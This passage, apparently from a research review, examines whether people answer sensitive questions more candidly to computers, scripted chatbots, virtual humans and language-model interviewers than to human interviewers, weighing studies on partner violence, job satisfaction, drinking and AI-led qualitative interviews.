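Cullen assumes that the method with the highest rate is usually closest to the truth, at least when an admission is shameful. She argues that women have good reasons to hide violence and hardly any reason to invent it, especially in a list experiment, where no one could offer them help based on their answer. Cullen also cites a study by Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, who compared survey answers with the actual result of an abortion referendum in Mississippi. When asked directly, too few people said they had voted against the restrictions. A list experiment came closer to the true figure,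 and no method overestimated it.

This is a good argument about lying, but people can also answer wrongly because they are confused, which can raise the rate.

*Private but Misunderstood* (Park, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) examined this problem in an experiment with 2,998 women in rural Liberia and Malawi. Before the questions on violence, every woman used ACASI to answer five questions to which the answer should have been yes, including "Are you a woman?" and whether it had rained in her village in the past year. Only 62 percent in Malawi and 70 percent in Liberia got all five right. Some of the wrong answers may have come from reasonable readings of the question. For example, field staff suggested that women who said they had not slept in the past week meant they had not slept well.

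The researchers then randomly assigned the women to ACASI or an interviewer for the rest of the questions, including some about farm work, trips to the market and meals, which nobody should need privacy to answer truthfully. The method still changed the answers to three of these four harmless questions in Malawi and two of the four in Liberia, mostly in the direction that random answers would produce. The reported rate of partner violence also rose with ACASI, by 13 percentage points in Malawi and 4 in Liberia, but the researchers can't rule out that the increase is spurious.

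| Country and question | Face to face | ACASI | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal: physical or sexual violence by a partner, ever | 18.9% | 26.2% | not used |
| Rwanda: pushed or thrown by husband, past year | 9.3% | 10.3% | 20.6% |
| Nigeria: slapped, pushed or shaken by husband, past year | 19.2% | not used | 26.6% |
| Malawi: any emotional, physical or sexual violence by a partner, past year | 20% | 33% | not used |
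| Liberia: any emotional, physical or sexual violence by a partner, past year | 38% | 42% | not used |

An earlier version of the paper, by Park, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021), has a simple formula for what guessing does to a yes-or-no question:

recorded rate = (1 − q) × p + q × 0.5

Here p is the true rate and q is the share of people who answer at random. Suppose 20 percent of women have experienced some form of violence and a third of all women answer at random. The two thirds who understand the question add 13.3 percentage points to the recorded rate (two thirds of 20). Those who answer at random say yes half the time, which adds another 16.7 points. The recorded rate is therefore 30 percent, even though no woman has become more candid. If the true rate were 80 percent, the same random answering would lower the recorded rate to 70 percent.

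The problem gets worse when researchers combine several questions and count anyone who says yes to at least one. A woman who guesses on three questions has a seven in eight chance of saying yes at least once. In the example, the recorded rate would then be about 42 percent.

A third is probably too high an estimate of the share of women who guessed. With the study's failure rates, the formula predicts that about 23 percent of women in Malawi and 25 percent in Liberia would say yes to a typical question on violence. The actual figures were about 12 and 17 percent, up from 7 and 14 percent face to face. Many women who got an easy question wrong must therefore have understood most of the others. But guessing could still explain the whole increase if only about 12 percent of women in Malawi and 8 percent in Liberia had guessed, and more women than that failed at least one of the three simplest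 questions.

When the true rate is very low, even fewer random answers can inflate the reported rate. In the study of American teenagers, the rate would rise from 1.5 percent to 5.5 percent if about 8 percent of the boys answered at random. There is no evidence here that they did, but the possibility makes the tripled rate weaker evidence of candor than it seems.

Guessing does not seem to explain the results in Senegal. Women there had to pass the test questions before using the tablet, which should have removed many of the most confused. Also, someone who guesses will say yes to at least one question in nearly every set, so guessing should add the most where the face-to-face rate is lowest. The opposite happened for violence by people other than a partner. Reports of emotional violence rose by 10.7 points from a face-to-face rate of 52 percent, while reports of physical violence rose by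 only 6.1 points from 19 percent.

One result from Senegal looks odd. The share of women who said they had sought help in the past year to stop a partner's violence rose from 3 to 17 percent, a larger increase than for reports of any type of violence. Peterman and colleagues attribute this to the shame of taking a family matter outside the home. They may be right, but confusion about the question is hard to rule out.

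In *More Is Not Always Better*, Marc Höglinger and Ben Jann (2018) showed that a survey method can yield higher estimates of sensitive behaviour because it is inaccurate. They had people play dice games in which the researchers could tell who cheated, and then asked about cheating in several ways. In one method, designed to protect privacy, people say only whether their answers to a sensitive and a harmless question are the same or different. This method classified many honest players as cheaters. If the researchers had only compared rates, as most studies do, these errors would have looked like more honest answers.

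People sometimes report more to a human interviewer than to a computer. Park and colleagues cite a study at American nutrition clinics in which face-to-face interviews were more effective than a computer at identifying women who had experienced partner violence. They also cite a study at a syringe exchange, where people reported more stigmatised behaviour with ACASI but less psychological distress. People may confide distress more readily to someone who seems to care, or they may exaggerate it for a sympathetic listener. Assuming that higher reporting is more accurate would favour the computer for stigmatised behaviour and the interviewer for distress, without any evidence about which answers were true.

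The interviewer's skill also matters. In a survey in Serbia, 26 percent of women reported violence to new interviewers who had two and a half weeks of training on the subject, compared with 21 percent of women interviewed by professionals who had less than a day of such training. That gap is as big as many of the gaps between human interviewers and machines, so the result of comparing the two depends partly on which human interviewers are used.

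Even if fewer women report violence to a person, those who do may disclose much more than a form would collect. Park and colleagues' interviewers said afterwards that, among women who had reported violence face to face, 44 percent in Liberia and 28 percent in Malawi had told them more than the questions asked for.

### Job satisfaction in Britain

Values and needs are closer to attitudes than to acts of violence, and one of the clearest examples for attitudes comes from the UK's Skills and Employment Survey. Researchers have interviewed workers face to face for the survey every few years since 1986. In 2024, they also gave the questionnaire to a separate group online for the first time. In the face-to-face interviews, 14 percent said they were dissatisfied with their job, compared with 23 percent online. O'Connor (2026) reports these figures in *هل يبوح الناس للذكاء الاصطناعي بما لا يقولونه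 للبشر؟*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times column.

The face-to-face figure was 17 percent in 2012, so the interviews suggest that British workers have become a little happier. If the survey had moved entirely online in 2024, discontent would have appeared to rise by a third. Francis Green, one of the academics behind the survey, attributes the gap to social desirability bias.

The survey did not randomly assign people to the two groups, however. Butt, Jessop and colleagues (2025) explain in *Skills and Employment Survey 2024*, the survey's own report on the change of mode, that interviewers called at a fresh random sample of addresses and interviewed 2,824 people, 32 percent of those eligible. The 1,892 people in the online group, about a hundred of whom answered by telephone, belonged to a standing panel of people who had taken part in an earlier survey and agreed to answer more.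 Counting everyone who refused or dropped out at any stage, the response rate for this group was only about 5 percent. People who join survey panels may well differ from those who don't, and are possibly more inclined to complain.

Butt and colleagues examined how far such differences could explain the results. After they weighted both groups to match the working population by age, sex, education, occupation, region and ethnicity, 161 of 312 questions still showed an average difference of at least 3 percentage points. They then also controlled for characteristics such as marital status, health, working hours and type of contract, but this only reduced the number of questions with a notable difference from 233 to 231. The measured characteristics therefore explain very little, though the researchers say they can't rule out the influence of others.

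The direction of the differences fits Green's explanation. Before the survey began, the researchers listed questions on which they expected people to give an interviewer more positive answers. The online group gave less positive answers to 81 percent of these, and 63 percent of the differences were statistically significant. But 49 percent of the questions where they had expected mode to have no effect also showed a notable difference. Some of these were about attitudes to the employer, where social desirability might play a part after all. The rest suggest that the two groups also differed in some other way.

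A randomised experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from the mode. In *Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Mixed-Mode Survey Designs on Item Measurement*, Wright, Tomova and colleagues (2026) assigned people aged 20 to 40 in England to a web questionnaire, a video interview or an in-person interview, and 1,692 took part. Most effects were small, and only 8 of 111 comparisons exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, 7 of them between the web and in-person interviews. The largest difference was in life satisfaction, which was 0.27 standard deviations lower on the web. People on the web also reported more depression and anxiety, less trust in others and lower incomes, although many in-person participants would not give their income.

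If job satisfaction follows a bell curve, a rise from 14 to 23 percent dissatisfied corresponds to a drop in average satisfaction of about 0.34 standard deviations. A drop of 0.27, as in the experiment, would bring the dissatisfied share to about 21 percent, so the mode would account for roughly seven of the nine points, and selection and everything else for the other two. Given the experiment's margin of error, the mode could account for anything from four points to the whole gap. This estimate is rough because life satisfaction differs from job satisfaction and the randomisation was imperfect. The in-person group included more men and more people with few qualifications, though the researchers adjusted for these differences.

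Video interviews gave results much closer to those of in-person interviews than to those of web surveys. A person on a screen apparently has nearly the same effect as a person in the room. The experiments with virtual humans test whether an artificial character on a screen does too.

It is less clear that people were hiding anything. The in-person group answered some questions, including the one on life satisfaction, on a computer the interviewer handed them. No one heard their answers, yet they still reported being more satisfied than people on the web did. In the British work survey, most people in the face-to-face group also filled in the section on well-being at work by themselves, but that section still showed many differences from the online group. These results are hard to explain if people hold back only when they believe someone is taking in their answers.

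Having an interviewer nearby may be enough to make people cautious. Or the people with an interviewer nearby may really have felt better, because they had just spent time talking to an attentive person, whereas more of the web respondents answered late at night or early in the morning. In that case, both groups may have been candid about how they felt at that moment, and no record could show which answer was accurate.

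## Experiments with scripted chatbots and virtual humans

An AI interviewer replies to people, unlike a form or a recorded voice, so it might bring back some of the caution they feel with a human interviewer. Researchers began testing this long before language models existed, using scripted chatbots and virtual humans, which are animated on-screen characters that talk to people. Often a hidden person chose the replies because the software of the time could not keep up a conversation.

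Many current claims that people are more open with AI go back to these experiments. For example, a Fast Company article on why AI coaching often works centres on one from 2014, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies (*Dr. Gale Lucas’s Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company*).

### A listener behind the screen

The institute, part of the University of Southern California, ran that experiment itself. Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 adults through the classified-ads site Craigslist and paid them to be interviewed by an animated woman in a mock health screening. She began with easy questions, such as where the person came from, then asked about symptoms like trouble sleeping, and ended with cheerful questions, such as what the person was most proud of. She also nodded, asked for more detail and replied with phrases like "I'm sorry to hear that".

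The researchers told a random half of the participants that artificial intelligence controlled the character. They told the others that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and choose her replies from a set of recordings. Separately, they randomised whether software or a hidden person actually controlled her, so what they told participants was often untrue.

All participants were alone in the room, talked to the same character, and were told that the system preserved their anonymity. The two groups differed only in whether they believed a person was listening at that moment.

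People who believed the character was automated were less afraid of being judged than people who believed a person controlled it, with average scores of 16.5 and 18.6. The paper reports this difference as 0.75 standard deviations, but its means and standard errors imply about 0.4. The people who believed the character was automated also scored 0.37 standard deviations lower on impression management. Whether software or a person actually controlled the character made no difference to either score, even though the software made more mistakes and people found it harder to use.

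Both scores come from questionnaires that people filled in after the interview. The impression management scale asks whether they agree with implausibly good descriptions of themselves, such as "I never regret my decisions". It therefore shows how people presented themselves on a form a few minutes later, and only indirectly whether they had tried to look better when talking to the character. A journal article on the research, with Gale Lucas as first author, included measures of the interview itself. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, coders rated people who believed the character was automated as more open, and facial expression software detected more sadness in their faces.

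USC Today, the university's news site, reported that people had been "more honest about their symptoms". The measurements don't establish this, because only a separate diagnosis could have shown whose account was accurate.

The results are also fairly fragile. Both differences only just reached statistical significance. After each interview, the researchers asked participants who had controlled the character and excluded everyone whose answer didn't match what they had been told beforehand, apparently around 60 people. Excluding them undoes part of the random assignment. Someone in the "automated" group who felt judged might have decided that a person was controlling the character, and so been excluded. The comparison would then overstate how much the description relaxed people.

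It is also unclear what the "human" group was reacting to, because an unseen stranger watching from another room is more unsettling than most interviewers. One participant called it "weird" and claimed they would have said much more without the listeners. Another, who believed the interviewer was automated, said that "a human being would be judgmental". The experiment is good evidence that people relax when they think nobody is listening, but it had no ordinary human interviewer or form for comparison.

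### A supposed chatbot and a supposed person

Four years later, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner found no such difference in online text chats. They randomly assigned people to discuss either their feelings about something that worried them or their schedule for the day. Every partner was human, but the researchers told some participants that they were chatting with a chatbot. Ho explains in *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, in Public Health Post, that real chatbots could not yet give good, specific replies to an emotional disclosure.

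Participants felt better and more understood after talking about their feelings than after talking about their schedule, and the benefit was the same whether they believed their partner was a chatbot or a person. They also disclosed just as much when they believed it was a chatbot.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Ho and colleagues had only 98 participants, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*. If about 49 people had each kind of partner, the experiment would have missed a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time. The situations also differed. A sympathetic stranger in a text chat can't see the participant's face, so participants who thought their partner was human probably had less to fear than people who thought someone was watching them on a screen.

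A larger experiment makes chance a less likely explanation for the null result. *Digital Confessions*, with 286 participants, found no difference in how intimate people rated their own disclosures to a human and to a chatbot. An experiment of that size would usually detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. But these ratings may not reflect what people actually said, since someone who expects to tell a chatbot more may also apply a stricter standard for what counts as intimate.

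People may be less afraid of a machine but also make less effort with it, and the effects on what they reveal could cancel out. Schechtman and Horowitz had people type to a computer that gave scripted replies, and told some of them that they were talking to a person in the next room. Those people did much more to establish a relationship. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which the difference in effort seems to have mattered more than the difference in fear. People opened up more to a chatbot with a human name and introduction, though the effects were not dramatic.

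Telling people they are talking to a machine probably affects disclosure differently depending on the situation. It should increase disclosure most when people have something to hide and fear a listener's opinion. In a friendly conversation about everyday worries, it may have no effect, or make people a little less forthcoming.

### Making the machine more human

Other researchers made it clear to people that they were dealing with a machine and varied how human it seemed. If people respond to computers as social actors, they should give more flattering answers to a machine that seems more human.

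The largest of these experiments, reported in *Social Presence in Web Surveys* (Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, 2001), found almost no sign that humanlike features in a questionnaire change what people admit. The researchers randomly gave 3,047 people different versions of a web questionnaire. Some saw photographs of a male or female researcher with a friendly greeting, while others saw only a logo. Some versions also thanked people by name and repeated their earlier answers back to them. The researchers counted up to seven embarrassing admissions per person, such as using cocaine or not voting. The average was 3.27 with the logo, 3.21 with the man's picture and 3.31 with the woman's. The personal feedback made no difference either.

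Kim, Lee and Gweon (2019), in *Comparing Data from Chatbot and Web Surveys*, cite a later article by Tourangeau and colleagues as showing that people disclose less about drug use to a more humanised web survey. The 2001 results don't support that. For instance, 15.3 percent of respondents reported lifetime cocaine use in the more interactive version and 14.2 percent in the less interactive one, a small difference in the opposite direction.

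Lind and colleagues (2013), in *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?*, used animated faces, which imitate a person more closely than a photograph on a web page does. They assigned 235 people to a human interviewer, to a recorded voice with no face, or to one of two virtual interviewers whose faces moved more or less. All four used the same interviewer's voice, and the animators copied that interviewer's facial movements. On most of the questions they compared, people disclosed more to the voice alone than to any interviewer with a face. *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents*, a later paper by Conrad, Schober and colleagues (2015), summarises the experiment as finding few if any differences between the virtual interviewers and the human one. On some questions, people disclosed less when the virtual face moved more.

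This result suggests that a face can cancel the advantage of automation, although the analysis probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers compared the virtual interviewers only on the ten questions where the voice-only and human interviewers had already produced different answers. Some of those differences must have been partly due to chance, so selecting those questions favors the voice-only version in further comparisons.

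In the California experiment, people were more relaxed with a face they thought was automated than with the same face and a hidden listener, but they might have been more relaxed still with no face. Gratch and colleagues concede that virtual humans may prompt more impression management than a form does. They also mention a study by Vardoulakis in which patients' answers to a virtual human became more socially desirable over time, while answers to a text-based system became less so. *Counseling Chatbot Design* reports that people disclosed less to a counselling chatbot when it had a visual appearance.

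### Replies that fit the answer

Most AI interviewers work by text and have no face, so the effect of relevant replies matters more for them. *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance* (Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 165 American students. Some answered a human interviewer, some filled in a web survey, and the rest typed to a chatbot.

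Every chatbot opened with small talk. If a student mentioned swimming, one version replied that water sports were fun and asked how often the student went. The other asked what else the student enjoyed doing, whatever the answer had been. Both then asked the same questions about drinking, diet and exercise. Half of the chatbots in each version also had an animated face.

Average answers to the drinking questions were as follows.

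| Question | Human interviewer | Chatbot with relevant replies | Chatbot with generic replies | Web survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks in a typical week | 3.7 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Days drunk in the past month | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

Students reported less drinking to the human interviewer than to the chatbots, and less to the chatbot with relevant replies than to the one with generic replies. The difference between the two kinds of chatbot was significant for days drunk but not for drinks per week. Answers about fruit, vegetables and exercise hardly differed between interviewers, as one would expect if embarrassment caused the differences in reported drinking. The animated face had no significant effect, but it was only a looping picture that didn't react.

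The researchers conclude that the more capable chatbot received less accurate information. This assumes that the higher figures are closer to the truth, but the researchers had no record of what anyone drank. The web survey gives some reason to doubt the assumption, because students reported 2.5 days drunk in the survey and 4.2 to the generic chatbot, even though the survey was at least as private. Perhaps some students exaggerated to a chatbot that obviously wasn't following what they said. The difference could also be due to chance, since the survey and human interviewer groups had only 51 students in total.

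A few lines of small talk seem to have had a surprisingly large effect, given that personal feedback had none among 3,047 web respondents. The larger experiment deserves more weight, but it tested a weaker treatment. Its program repeated people's answers in a stock sentence, whereas the students' chatbot told a hiker that it had been wanting to try hiking for a while. The effect of relevant replies might therefore come partly from the chatbot pretending to have a personal life.

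Rhim and colleagues (2022), in *Application of humanization to survey chatbots*, gave 59 adolescents of middle-school age either a plain survey chatbot or one that introduced itself, used their names, varied its response speed and echoed their answers. The adolescents disclosed more to the humanised chatbot and liked it better, but their answers also showed more social desirability bias. Tirumala and colleagues, who cite this result, call the increase in bias slight. Because the humanised chatbot had all four features at once, the experiment could not separate their effects.

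Warmth doesn't always increase disclosure. Conrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which students revealed more about love and relationships to a talkative virtual interviewer. But Kim and colleagues cite one in which people confided more in a reserved, assertive agent than in a warm, cheerful one.

An interviewer that can respond helps when people misunderstand a question. Conrad and colleagues gave 73 people fictional scenarios about housing, work and purchases, then had a virtual interviewer ask them 12 questions from American government surveys. The researchers knew the right answers because they had written the scenarios. A hidden operator let some of the virtual interviewers explain what a question meant, such as whether a den that someone sleeps in counts as a bedroom. People answered these interviewers more accurately, but a more mobile face made no difference to accuracy. Nobody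 had a reason to hide anything about the scenarios, so the gain came from better understanding. The same responsiveness could make people less candid about their drinking.

### Chatbots and web forms

A second group of researchers studied whether a chatbot could stop people from answering web surveys carelessly. They mostly measured effort and detail, but people now often cite their results as evidence that chatbots produce "better" or more open answers.

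Kim and colleagues gave 117 Korean teenagers a long questionnaire about internet use, either as a web form or through a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. They looked for satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the right one. A common sign is choosing the same point on the scale for question after question. The teenagers did this less with the chatbot, especially when it wrote in a casual style, but a casual style made no difference on the form.

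Some of this may be due to the web form's layout rather than to conversation. The form set out its questions in a grid, with the same answer options across every row, which made it easy to click straight down one column. A fair test would also need a form that showed one question at a time. Even then, more varied ratings would show only that people had paid attention, not that they had answered honestly. A teenager who wanted to hide a gaming habit could carefully vary the ratings to make it look smaller.

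Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, studied a chatbot that handled open questions. It could ask for more after an answer such as "not bad", and could deal with people who replied with a question of their own. Zarouali, Araujo and colleagues report in *Comparing chatbots and online surveys for (longitudinal) data collection* that this chatbot got more engagement than a web survey and drew answers that were more informative, relevant, specific and clear. These qualities make an answer more useful to a researcher, but an invented story can have them too.

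Zarouali and colleagues got a less encouraging result. For 14 days, 304 people in the Netherlands answered daily questions about the news they had read or watched, either on a web form or through a chatbot in a messaging app. The web form often produced better data, and people found the chatbot less enjoyable, less useful and less secure. This chatbot only went through a fixed list of questions, so the advantage that Xiao and colleagues found probably came from the follow-up questions rather than the chat window. People who feel less secure in a messaging app may also be less candid there than on a form, though the experiment did not measure that.

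### What carries over to language models

Language models can now write the fluent replies that once required a hidden person, so the older experiments with hidden operators may be a better guide to them than those with scripted chatbots. Ho and colleagues gave people attentive human replies labelled as a chatbot's, which is roughly what a language model now provides, and people disclosed as much as they did when they believed they were talking to a person. In the California experiment, people were no more afraid of judgement when a skilled human operator replaced the clumsy software. Both results suggest that fluency alone won't make people hold back.

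The experiment on students' drinking suggests the opposite. A language model fits almost every reply to the last answer, so people should be somewhat less candid with it than on a form, though perhaps still more candid than with a human interviewer. The students' chatbot without a face is the closest match to a text-based AI interviewer, and relevant replies seemed to have a larger effect there. They lowered reported drinking by 0.79 on the researchers' standardised scale, compared with 0.24 when the chatbot had a face. With so few students in each group, though, that difference could easily be chance.

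The effect of calling an interviewer a machine may have changed more since 2014. Participants then heard that the system chose its replies using "a complex series of equations", and probably few of them expected it to form an opinion of them. People who have used a language model know that it can comment on their character in detail. The California researchers also promised everyone anonymity, which a company's AI interviewer may not offer.

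Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, show that the label still matters with a language model. In two experiments, 492 people exchanged increasingly personal answers with a partner whose replies had come from either humans or a language model. In the more emotional conversations, people felt closer to the language model than to the human partners, but only when the researchers had labelled it as human. The researchers attribute this greater closeness to how much the model disclosed about itself. An AI interviewer that admits to being an AI and doesn't invent personal experiences would have neither advantage. Feeling close to a partner also doesn't guarantee candour, as the adolescents' answers to the humanised chatbot suggest.

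The scripted experiments provide the least evidence about values. Most asked about drink, drugs, health or feelings, and few of the chatbots could probe people's reasons, so the experiments can't show whether follow-up questions change people's views. The large web survey did ask about attitudes, and those answers changed even though admissions of drug use did not. People gave slightly more feminist answers about the roles of men and women when they saw a picture of the female researcher than when they saw the male one, a difference of roughly 0.12 standard deviations. Tourangeau and colleagues suggest that the picture may simply have made people think of women, and that they were not necessarily being polite to her. If so, an interviewer can change what people report about their values even when they aren't hiding anything.

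## Language-model interviewers compared with human interviewers

Language models have interviewed thousands of people, but few studies have had a human interviewer ask a comparable group the same questions. The studies that made this comparison mostly measured how much people said and how specific they were. The best-controlled comparison outside job interviews involved 41 students, while a larger randomised experiment exists for job interviews.

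### The same chat window for both

Guven and colleagues asked university students about getting help with their studies. The interview guide covered a time when the student had asked for help and received it, and a time when they had needed help but hadn't asked. The researchers randomly assigned 20 students to an AI interviewer and 21 to a human one. The two human interviewers had some training but were not experts.

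The AI asked an average of 31 questions per interview, while the human interviewers asked 14. Students wrote 65 percent more to the AI over the whole interview, about 3,200 characters compared with 2,000. Their individual answers to it were shorter, at 112 characters compared with 150, but that difference could be due to chance.

Most of the extra text seems to come from the AI's speed. A human interviewer took about 39 seconds to read an answer and type the next question, and the AI took 3. In total, students waited about nine minutes with a human interviewer and a minute and a half with the AI, in interviews that averaged 27 and 30 minutes. Excluding the waiting, students in both groups wrote about 112 characters a minute, so the longer transcripts are not evidence that they were more willing to talk to the AI. The researchers also set a maximum of 44 questions in the interview guide, which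 seven of the AI interviews reached.

Coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale, without seeing labels showing who had led each interview. Answers averaged 3.6 with the AI and 3.8 with the human interviewers, which is not a statistically significant difference. But the confidence interval is wide, running from a human advantage of 0.71 points to an AI advantage of 0.36, so the experiment could have missed a human advantage of half a point, which is a lot on this scale. Nearly all the answers were on topic in both groups.

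Only students with the AI interviewer skipped questions. Everyone had a skip button, and five of the 20 used it, 22 times in total. They had more questions to skip, but at the same rate the human interviews would have produced about ten skips instead of none. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may have fewer social consequences, that students may have treated the AI interview more like a survey, or that the AI's persistent probing may have become repetitive.

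If refusing a machine is easier, that would fit the results from Senegal, where women were more likely to refuse a question or say they didn't know on a tablet than with an interviewer. It would also mean that a skipped question does not always mean lost information. A student who doesn't want to explain why she never asked for help might skip the question with an AI but give a human interviewer a polite excuse that looks like a complete answer.

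The AI interviewer ran on OpenHermes 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small enough for researchers to run themselves. Most other AI interviewers use much larger commercial models. Gårdhus and colleagues, who built the platform, report that a larger model has improved the follow-up questions in their newer experiments. The design also limited the human interviewers, who had to type and left out the friendly introduction that usually helps people open up. A better model and a good human interviewer meeting the student in person might both have done better, so the experiment provides little evidence about how those two would compare.

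Guven and colleagues did not measure candour, but they could still count how many students in each group made the mild confession that they had been too embarrassed to ask for help. Outsiders can't do this because the researchers promised the students confidentiality and have not published the transcripts. Accuracy would be harder to check, since nobody records the help that students didn't ask for.

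### Smaller and looser comparisons

An earlier experiment by Wuttke and colleagues included only six interviews by humans and five by an AI, all about politics and democracy. Answers averaged 52 words with the AI and 33 words with the human interviewers, who were fellow students. People spoke to the human interviewers but could type or dictate to the AI. Those who typed wrote about 21 words per answer, and the one person who dictated throughout spoke about 63. Whether the AI got longer answers than the human interviewers therefore depended on whether people typed or dictated.

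Coders rated answers to the AI as less specific than answers to human interviewers, at 3.1 compared with 3.6. Eleven interviews can't establish much, but the difference is in the same direction as the one Guven and colleagues found and well within the confidence interval they reported. A fellow student watched each AI interview to note technical problems, so Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether people discuss sensitive topics more freely without a human present.

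Liu and Yu (2025) make much stronger claims in *MimiTalk*. They compared 121 interviews by their own AI system with 1,271 interviews from a collection of media transcripts, and concluded that the AI interviews were richer in information. Interviewees' vocabulary, one of their measures, was more varied in the AI interviews, but someone giving a media interview differs from someone using a research platform in many ways, including the size of the audience.

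Liu and Yu tried to correct for this by matching interviews of similar length and topic. After matching, interviewees used less varied vocabulary with the AI than with human interviewers, the opposite of the first result. Liu and Yu take this to mean the AI got more focused answers. But if more varied answers count as richer and less varied ones as more focused, either result would have favored the AI.

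Liu and Yu's claim about candour comes from a separate set of interviews with ten academics about using AI in research. Some had a human interviewer and some had the AI. Reviewers analysed the transcripts without knowing which kind of interviewer had been used. Liu and Yu report that people were franker with the AI, particularly about academic integrity and unethical uses of AI, but they give no count of admissions. They also report that the human interviews contained more detailed accounts of bad experiences with AI, which is hard to reconcile with people being franker with the AI in general. The two groups also included people from different fields, such as a philosopher in the human interviews and an atmospheric scientist in the AI interviews.

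In telephone surveys, AI interviewers have sometimes drawn out less than a person would. Lang and Eskenazi (2025), in *Telephone Surveys Meet Conversational AI*, tested a system built for the research company 60 Decibels, mainly on university students in Peru. It made 2,539 direct calls, and 131 people completed the survey. Lang and Eskenazi judge that it handled fixed questions about as well as an experienced interviewer. However, it usually accepted brief or vague answers to open questions and moved on. Its calls lasted seven minutes on average, and the researchers estimate that a human interviewer would take about 15 minutes with the same questionnaire.

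No human interviewers conducted the same survey, so these comparisons rest on what Lang and Eskenazi know of such interviews. Between this survey and the student experiment, one AI interviewer often probed up to its limit and the other hardly probed at all, so transcript length depends heavily on how the researchers set up the system. The polling company Gallup has run far larger telephone pilots, with more than half a million call attempts in seven languages, to work out the legal, technical and methodological questions before any wider use.

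In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice system based on GPT-4o interview 15 students in the United States about using AI tools, and classified each of the 428 things it said. Only 21 were requests for more detail or an example. The researchers had told the system to ask one question at a time, but 29 percent of the turns in which it asked a question contained more than one, and students often answered only the first. It also interrupted students, and once ended an interview while the student was still engaged.

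These studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may probe better and follow instructions more closely, which would probably change the length and detail of the answers. The effect on candour is less clear, because the experiments with scripted chatbots give some reason to think people hold back more from a machine that responds well.

### When an AI asks about AI

Several of these interviews were about AI itself, where any politeness towards an AI interviewer should be easiest to see. Liu and Yu asked the ten academics how much they trusted AI-generated content. Those with a human interviewer mostly put their trust at 30 to 70 percent, and those with the AI at 40 to 80 percent. Liu and Yu suggest that the AI provided a more neutral setting. But if people treat computers as social actors, as one theory holds, they may speak more kindly of AI when an AI is asking. The gap could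 also reflect who was in each group, since there were so few participants and they came from different fields.

The AI interviewer may also push people's opinions in favour of AI. In one interview that Zhang and colleagues quote, a student described how companies might use AI to train new employees. The interviewer replied that using AI this way could "definitely speed up learning processes" before asking about possible downsides. The student then described several, so the remark evidently did not silence criticism, but the interviewer had given an opinion before the student had settled on one. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from praising the effort someone puts into an answer, which can encourage people to say more without telling them what to think. Their system gave opinions and praised effort, often in the same reply.

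A human interviewer who likes AI could make the same mistake. To find out whether an AI interviewer gets more favourable opinions of AI, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an AI or a human interviewer and ask everyone the same question. The interviewer's comments would also have to be neutral in both groups. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether people were being polite to the interviewer or had been persuaded by the comments.

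### What people say they prefer

When asked about AI interviewers, people often respond favourably. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI interviewer telephoned members of a representative panel of American adults. Most said they were at least as comfortable answering sensitive questions from an AI as from a person. Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland conducted 395 AI-led interviews about investing in the stock market. Liu and Yu report that participants in that study preferred an AI interviewer to a human one.

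Geiecke and Jaravel also asked respondents for their preferences and had experts rate the transcripts' quality. But Guven and colleagues point out that even the November 2025 version of their paper does not compare AI-led interviews with human-led ones. Someone who has just finished an AI interview can say whether it was pleasant, but has to imagine a human interviewer to judge whether one would have been better.

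Most of the people who give these opinions completed the interview. People who dislike talking to an AI are presumably among the first to leave, so their views are missing. In Peru, about 5 percent of the direct calls led to a complete survey. Of the 41 people who opened the link to an early test of Liu and Yu's system, 20 finished, and they reported less anxiety than in traditional interviews. The few participants in the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues were less enthusiastic. They were equally satisfied with both kinds of interview, but rated the AI one as less interesting and were less inclined to repeat it, possibly because the voice recording kept failing.

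Even if people do prefer AI interviewers, that would not show that they reveal more to them. Liu and Yu suggest that the preference in Chopra and Haaland's interviews may reflect less social desirability bias. But people may instead prefer an AI interviewer for reasons unrelated to candour, such as finishing quickly, choosing their own time, or not being pressed when they give a short answer.

In the interviews by Zhang and colleagues, five of the 15 students said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share with the AI because nobody seemed to be observing or judging them. One called the conversation "more anonymous". A researcher was on the video call the whole time, which suggests that people can relax even when someone is listening, as long as they aren't thinking about that person. A student who spoke English as a second language liked that the AI showed no confusion or impatience.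 But another student "didn't feel the need to delve deeper" into the answers. If people are less afraid of an AI but also feel less obliged to explain themselves to it, they might admit more embarrassing facts while giving fewer details about them.

The students described these feelings to a human researcher who had helped build the system, so politeness may have influenced their account of how the way of asking affected them.

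### A trial of honesty in Kenya

A trial in Kenya is designed to measure some of what the other studies leave out. In *Validating AI Voice Agent Methodologies for Behavioral Data Collection in Kenya*, Koca, Wanjeri and colleagues (2026) plan to interview 800 members of an existing research panel by telephone about childhood vaccination. They will randomly assign half to a human interviewer and half to an AI voice agent.

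A slide presentation under the same title lists the researchers' measures, which include several tests of honesty. One is a five-question social desirability scale, which serves the same purpose as the impression management scale in the California experiment. If people distort their answers less with the AI, they should score lower on this scale when it interviews them.

Another is a randomised-response question on a sensitive topic, apparently family planning. Usually, a random method such as a coin toss tells some people to answer truthfully and others to give a fixed answer, so a "yes" doesn't reveal any individual's true answer. The researchers can still estimate the group's true rate because they know how many fixed answers to expect. This would be most useful if they also asked the question directly, since the gap between the two estimates would indicate how much people hide from each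 kind of interviewer. The method only works if people understand and follow the instructions, which may be harder over the telephone.

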